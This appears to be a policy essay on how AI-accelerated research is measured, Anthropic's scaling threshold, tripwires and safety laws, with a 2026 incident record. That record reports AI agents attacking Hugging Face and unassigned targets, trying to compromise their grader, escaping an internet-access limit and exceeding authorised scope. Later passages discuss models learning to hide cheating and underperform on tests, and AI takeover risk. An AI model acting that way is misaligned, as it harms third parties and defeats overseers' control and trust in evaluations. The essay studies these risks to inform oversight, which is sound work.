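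| August | Just below 2 | Effect of AI on Anthropic's research, by its private estimate (Brinsa) |
| September | At least 1.5 | Speed-up in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card (thezvi) |
| November | About 2, possibly 1.3 to 3 | Overall pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks (METR) |

The first two rows come from *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate. The September figure does not show a sustained doubling, though "at least" allows for one. If the column is read as a single trend, it appears to show sudden rises and falls that come only from changes in definition.

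Whether Anthropic has now crossed its threshold depends as much on the wording as on the data. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already met it.

Her reading is reasonable, because the policy counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, and requires only a plausible link to AI. One possible objection is that the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, and METR's baseline may have been slower than that. Treating METR's confidence interval as a probability distribution gives a roughly 40% chance that the rate of benchmark progress has at least doubled. That chance justifies building safeguards that take months to complete, though it is too low to declare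 a threshold crossed.

### How forecasters responded

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report. In the AI Futures Project's November update, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress soon, with AI systems potentially taking over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi covers both and considers the shift toward earlier dates right, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

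Doubling the pace of progress is not enough to move a forecast from 2030 to 2027. Suppose a milestone was due in mid-2030, about 3.6 years after METR published. At twice the expected pace, it would arrive in 1.8 years, around September 2028. For it to arrive by the end of 2027, progress would have to average more than three times the expected pace. News of a doubled pace should move the date even less if the old forecast already included some acceleration, as the AI Futures Project's models do. Moving the forecast all the way to 2027 requires another reason, such as a belief that AI is already closer to the milestone than previously thought or that progress will keep speeding up.

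In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) changed his mind on the first of these. He concluded that AI was already much better at research than he had realised, and was improving faster. He became much more inclined to expect full automation earlier, but only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. At the second stage, a doubling without a serious compute shortage rules out the strongest claims that experiments limit progress, but a shortage could still appear later. The third stage also looks a little stronger, because some recent progress came from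 AI becoming easier to improve.

A modest difference in how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next can change a forecast by years, and nobody can measure that speedup well. Suppose the first generation takes six months. If each later one takes two-thirds as long as the last, even an endless series of generations would fit into 18 months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the series would need five years. No real series could continue forever, but the same compounding affects shorter ones. Cotra's observation that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding in this way.

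METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would significantly limit progress in the next 12 months. This finding matters more for a 2027 forecast than the factor of 1.9, because it concerns whether progress can keep accelerating. It is also weaker, because METR's understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the study and METR was not confident in its final view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

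### Should one report move a forecast this far?

A median of 2027 implies at least a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of that year. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who previously put that chance at 20% should raise it to 50% only if METR's findings were four times as likely in a world where the milestone arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

The findings surprised well-informed people. METR had thought that a marked acceleration was unlikely, because research yields diminishing returns and progress had depended heavily on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

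thezvi objects that much of the evidence was already visible. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration for months, and the system card for Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. In his view, people who made a large revision in November were mostly correcting a failure to revise before. On the benchmark figure he is right, since a change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's uncertainty. But someone who had discounted the companies' claims as advertising had good reason to give more weight to the same claim from METR.

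METR's researchers reached their own conclusions, but their independence was limited because they relied on data that Anthropic chose to share. Anthropic had an incentive to show fast progress, because it was about to sell its shares to investors who might welcome it. It also had an incentive to show slower progress, because an acceleration of 2 would bring its own safety commitments into force. Outsiders can't tell which incentive was stronger.

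Redactions make it harder to judge how far AI speeds up AI research. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but acknowledged that readers now have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one, but forecasters can't check whether that is true, or how much stronger it is, without seeing the evidence.

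The public evidence seems to justify moving the forecast from 2030 to a year or two earlier. Moving it to 2027 depends mainly on further acceleration, the part of METR's case that readers can check least. Forecasters with other evidence may reasonably go further, but the November revisions aren't independent confirmations, because many of the forecasters were responding to the same report.

More of the evidence may become public. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to that policy. thezvi favours the journalist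 Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators read the full report without giving it to competitors.

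## Turning a warning into action

Access to the evidence inside Anthropic, whether by subpoena or by invitation, can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. The designers of a trigger have to decide in advance what to measure, who measures it, what value requires action, who must act, what they must do, and who checks.

The rule suggested earlier would require any company where AI does more than half of the research to admit outside inspectors within thirty days. It specifies the threshold, who must act and what they must do, but not who measures AI's share of the research or who checks the measurement. Suppose AI does 55 of every 100 hours' worth of research. A company that measures its own share could count another 15 hours of meetings and planning, all done by people, as research and report 48%, which is below the threshold.

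### Tripwires and limit evals

AI companies began to publish if-then commitments in late 2023. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses how to choose the "if". Karnofsky calls it a tripwire, meaning a capability that could lead to catastrophe and should therefore trigger strong and possibly expensive safeguards. By committing ahead of time, a company can prepare for such capabilities without slowing development before they appear.

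By Karnofsky's criteria, a good tripwire corresponds to a plausible way of causing harm and is one that models might reach fairly soon. Without safeguards, reaching it must create a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be difficult to adopt, because a company needs no special commitment to adopt easy ones. The tripwire must be described clearly enough for someone to design a test around it.

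He proposed six AI capabilities as tripwires. Two are guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, and helping a moderately resourced state build far more damaging ones. Two others are greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. The last two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

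Karnofsky would pair each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest test of the capability that anyone could, in principle, run and use for important decisions. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, developers might have it guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is slow and costly, so developers would mostly use cheaper ones, chosen so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

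However, a limit eval is a poor early warning. A model that passes has more or less reached the tripwire already, so a company without safeguards ready has no time left to build them. The warning has to come from the cheaper tests, but many of those are becoming too easy for models.

Karnofsky presented all this as a sketch. Companies weren't waiting for thorough analysis before building stronger models, so he thought they should make educated guesses and improve them. He set aside enforcement and accountability, where much of the trouble has since arisen.

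### What companies and laws require

By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce one. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

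The frameworks are especially vague about what a company must do and who decides. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores apply to documents, so a company may behave better than its framework requires, but outsiders can't count on that.

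Governments have begun to write these frameworks into law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules across several jurisdictions.

| Place | What developers must or should do | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53, in force since January 2026) | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
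| New York (RAISE Act, signed December 2025) | Publish a framework and carry it out | 72 hours for safety incidents |
| European Union (Code of Practice, voluntary) | Define risk tiers by capability, including one that no model has reached | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| China (framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, voluntary) | Add oversight near "yellow lines", and restrict development or release beyond "red lines" | None given |

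The European code comes closest to linking a forecast to a trigger, because developers who sign it agree to estimate when their models will pass the highest tier. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

California's law requires a company to follow its own framework, which is a weakness because the company can change its legal duty by rewriting the framework. Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine as $1 million per violation and note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of a leading training run at $100 million to $1 billion, so one fine would add at most 1% to that cost.

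### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy made an unusually firm pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training if a model reached a set threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026.

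Anthropic argued that a careful developer who paused alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

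Under the new version, Anthropic instead promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and keep a roadmap of safety goals. Its executives and board can veto large advances in capability. Anthropic also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, advocated the change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that he now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. His opinion deserves some weight because few people have thought about such commitments for longer, though the change also freed his employer from such a commitment.

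thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. But people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and he thinks that breaking them will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. In another post under the same title, thezvi describes the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

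Anthropic reasonably argues that pausing alone may avert little harm, or even add to it, if a less careful rival takes the lead. But the pledge to pause was useful even if Anthropic never had to do so, because it set a deadline. A company that must stop unless its safeguards are ready has a strong reason to finish them early, and much less reason if it can continue without them.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

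The revised policy still contains the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if the pace is observed or expected to double, plausibly because of AI. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, Anthropic would also reach its threshold for automated research if it built a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

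A doubled pace counts only if it also seems likely that even greater acceleration will follow if the trend continues. This condition distinguishes a lasting feedback loop from a single good year.

Cotra concluded on 6 November, the day after METR published its study, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share sale documents that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

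Earlier versions of the passage show that the company had only recently become sure. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that this doesn't contradict the determination, because the report's statement is about a single model and the determination is about where the company's research is heading.

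Cotra and Anthropic agree that the company has met the threshold, but Cotra relied mainly on METR's measurements and Anthropic relied on its own expectations. Acting on expectations gives more warning, because a benchmark trend shows the results of research already done, but expectations are harder to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and it had removed forecasts for future models from METR's public report.

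Cotra's reasoning also suggests that a doubling of overall progress is a late sign. If computing power grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress, so she estimates that they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, then

speed-up in algorithmic progress = √(speed-up in research labour)

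Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms, which requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Because new ideas get harder to find, she raises her estimate of the labour speed-up required today to about tenfold. In the same model, a threefold speed-up in labour would raise the overall pace by only 1.4 to 1.5 times, so a trigger based on labour could be reached much earlier. However, the main evidence on labour is staff's own estimates, which METR considered very weak.

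Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. In its policy, the company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, both people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models are aligned, and better tests of its safeguards against misuse. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them by itself.

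### The 2026 record

The year's most serious warning came in July, when a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that the agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to compromise the system grading them.

The table lists this incident with the year's other main signals. Most of the dates come from the companies. OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anadolu Agency, Axios, Reuters and Press Trust of India reported most of the rest.

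| Signal | Date | Response fixed in advance? | What followed | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | None reported | OpenAI moved to contain the agents, and later paused part of its training for two weeks | About a week to containment, five weeks to the announcement of the pause |
| Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | 30 July | None reported | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks | Announced a month later |
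| OpenAI can't rule out that GPT-6 Astra is Critical for cyber | 7 August | Yes, safeguards tied to the level | OpenAI paused internal Astra work that fell short of stronger controls | Announced the same day |
| OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical | 1 September | Yes, safeguards tied to the level | OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers | Announced the same day, two days before release began |
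| An OpenAI agent gets round a limit on internet access during training | 20 September | None reported | OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models | Within five days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Reported 28 September | None reported | OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October | Date of the tests not reported |
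| The summer's incidents and calls for a slowdown | July–September | No | Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors | 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| METR reports that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace | 5 November | Safety plans, but no delay | Anthropic declared its threshold met, then announced a training delay and limits on its new models | 5 days to the declaration, 25 to the other measures |

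The order of events doesn't always show the cause. Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the incident on the 20th, while Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government sites. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident prompted the training delay announced in November, and nobody has shown that METR's report prompted it.

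#### Before harm and after it

Four of the responses restricted a model before it had done the harm in question. OpenAI tightened its internal controls on GPT-6 Astra, limited access to the model's cyber abilities, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In the fourth response, in November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

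OpenAI's summer training pause and Anthropic's summer pauses followed actual break-ins. OpenAI's September pause followed failures to contain its agents, even if the incident on the 20th did little damage. The White House accord came after most of these.

Companies therefore acted before harm mainly by limiting who could use a finished model, the stage at which they lose little by waiting for test results. They interrupted training mostly after something had gone wrong, though Anthropic's delay was the main exception. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, four days before it gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber rating on its scale.

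OpenAI may have adopted even the measures on GPT-6 Astra partly in response to harm. It announced the stronger controls less than four weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so we can't tell from the record whether it would have been as strict without the attack.

Companies usually responded within days or weeks. The clearest response from a government took two and a half months and was not binding. In September the United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Neither these steps nor Burnham's three in Britain stopped or delayed a model.

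### Does any sign create agreement to act?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He drew on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

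Yudkowsky suggested that a fire alarm both tells people about a fire and lets them leave without feeling foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent for AI. He thought experts would keep disagreeing until very late, and most people would still feel free to carry on as before after each new result.

The events of September are a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models for two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and AI's much faster progress since the summer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and the Indian Express also counts Google DeepMind among the supporters. Leaders of rival companies had publicly acknowledged the same danger within weeks of a visible event, which is close to what Yudkowsky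 thought would not happen.

But they agreed to much less in practice. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a slowdown. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day as the last of them. Several people had warned publicly of the danger, but most of them did not then act on it.

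Yudkowsky's argument is weaker when people have already accepted a trigger for action. Under a trigger agreed in advance, the United Nations paid out before the Bangladesh floods without having to persuade anyone that week. Companies could likewise agree on a limit before they know which of them will reach it first, because once they know, the leader has the most to lose. Yudkowsky's argument still applies to getting the trigger adopted and to stopping a company from withdrawing once the limit becomes inconvenient.

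#### Incidents as warnings

Incidents persuade people whom benchmark scores don't, but people can draw very different conclusions from them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, and thought this could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, thinks the attack was close to how an attempted AI takeover would unfold. He thinks the main differences were that the agents had no ambition to take over completely and didn't see humans as obstacles. Someone less worried could reply that those differences are what separate the attack from a takeover.

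Incidents can also become less informative as companies respond to them. Christiano warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If training removes obvious misbehaviour faster than its cause, a year without incidents could reflect better concealment and be no more reassuring than a good result on a test on which models deliberately underperform.

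A frightening event doesn't necessarily lead to restraint either. After an AI-assisted attack, a government may spend more on AI for its defenders, which could be sensible but doesn't change how the next model is developed.

### Are automatic triggers unwise?

Sarma and colleagues warned against automatic triggers partly because people dispute what it means when AI reaches a threshold. They would instead use indicators to organise regular assessments and give officials a shared vocabulary.

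Anthropic's threshold bears out the prediction about disputes. By November, Cotra and Anthropic had both concluded that Anthropic met the threshold. METR's figure of 1.97, from Anthropic's August report, made an earlier crossing plausible, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it hadn't happened by mid-July.

The wider evidence is also disputed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI studied its own research using richer public data than METR could publish and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. The two companies may really differ, or the measure may not be reliable enough to base a legal threshold on.

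Such disputes matter most when a tiny difference determines whether a company must stop training. Under a rule that halts training at an acceleration of 2, a company at 1.97 could carry on as before. A graded rule would avoid this. Suppose a company must wait before using a new model to help build its successor, and the wait rises steadily from zero days at an acceleration of 1.5 to 90 days at 2.5. A company at 1.97 would wait 42 days and a company at 2 would wait 45, so neither would gain much by disputing a few hundredths.

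Grading doesn't help when the uncertainty is large. Under this rule, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would allow a wait from zero to the full 90 days. Somebody would still have to choose a number, or the rule would have to specify which end of the range to use.

OpenAI's August decision suggests that companies could also act while a warning is still in dispute. The company tightened its controls once it could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, more than three weeks before it settled the question. AI companies had done much the same in 2025 with biological risk. Acting before a dispute is settled will lead to more false alarms, so this approach suits measures that a company can easily reverse, such as limits on access, while a long halt to training needs firmer evidence.

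Sarma and colleagues' warning is therefore sound for expensive, all-or-nothing measures, but the record also shows a drawback of leaving everything to judgement. The companies had committed to few of the year's responses in advance, so they decided most of them case by case, while products were waiting for release and competitors were close behind.

### Do companies move the threshold?

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is the clearest evidence for this charge, because the company itself cited its competitors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that several measure their risk relative to competitors. If each company allows itself 10% more risk than the last one did, ten such steps raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level, even though no company has moved far from its rivals.

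*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, takes the complaint further. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy the good practices of a careful leading company. thezvi replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to stay in the lead, and that what the company considers good practice is still far from adequate.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic declared its threshold met based on what it expected to happen, although it could have argued that its acceleration was still just under 2. OpenAI gave up a planned release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its delay and other measures. One morning's share price proves little, but investors evidently didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

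Still, the companies chose these steps themselves and can reverse them. Outside checks also depend on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access like that of employees, but who gets access depends on company policy. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of METR's November report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position would have to withdraw from the work.

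#### A legal speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law binding on all AI developers, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would bar a newly trained model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety work.

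Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

One advantage of a fixed wait is that it matters more as development speeds up. The table uses the earlier example, in which the first generation takes six months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before. It shows how long ten generations would take if all other work on the next model stopped during each wait.

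| Wait for each model | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 14 days | 22 months |
| 60 days | 37 months |
| 90 days | 47 months |

On these assumptions, the legal version would at least double the time available, while Anthropic's version would add about four months. Real delays would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. The calculation supports Häggström's complaint about the present measure more than a complaint about the principle.

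A law would also stop a company from changing its own trigger, but it would hand the decision to a regulator, who could make mistakes or come under pressure. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei doesn't consider how to control the officials who could stop a model. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competitors. Parliament or Congress could partly address these objections by limiting the agency's powers and exempting smaller developers. No American law would bind Chinese companies, whose models Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

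### The case for slowing down before clearer signs

A government that waits for a clear trigger may not act in time if warning signs rarely create agreement, thresholds are disputed and companies can withdraw their promises. In his Hinton Lectures in November, Christiano argued that developers should probably slow down now.

He sees a high risk that AI systems will take over from humans within three years, and some risk even in the next 6 to 12 months. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He hopes for better, but thinks the danger would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He expects AI to begin automating AI research within a year or two, and doesn't think any available method can yet reliably stop models from cheating and deceiving people.

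His proposal is partly preparation. The industry would slow down until it had the security, governance and risk management to slow much more sharply later. In terms of the cost-loss rule, a moderate slowdown now would increase the share of a later response that governments and companies could complete in time. A trigger is of little use if nobody can carry out the response tied to it, and in 2026 there was no agreed way to halt several companies at once.

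Christiano acknowledges that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to draw on, so any probability is a personal judgement, and another person might say 10% or 90%. According to Mother Jones, expecting a catastrophe by May is an outlying view even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. OpenAI found a small increase in its own pace, which also counts against the shortest timelines.

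But the argument doesn't depend on Christiano's exact numbers. In the invented cost-loss example, a measure costing 100 was worth taking at once if the chance of a crossing was above 33%, and a much larger possible loss would lower that threshold. Someone who thinks the danger is considerably less likely than Christiano does could still support an inexpensive slowdown. The case for a long halt depends much more on the probability, and on whether rivals would also stop.

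Unlike people who want to stop AI development, Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. But he too wants progress slow enough for safety work to keep up. He and Christiano therefore both favour slowing down on today's evidence, though Christiano is far more pessimistic about what will happen otherwise.

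Anthropic's training delay is the closest thing so far to a test of that approach. The company has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. The decision has a date and a responsible company, but Anthropic itself judges how much progress is enough.
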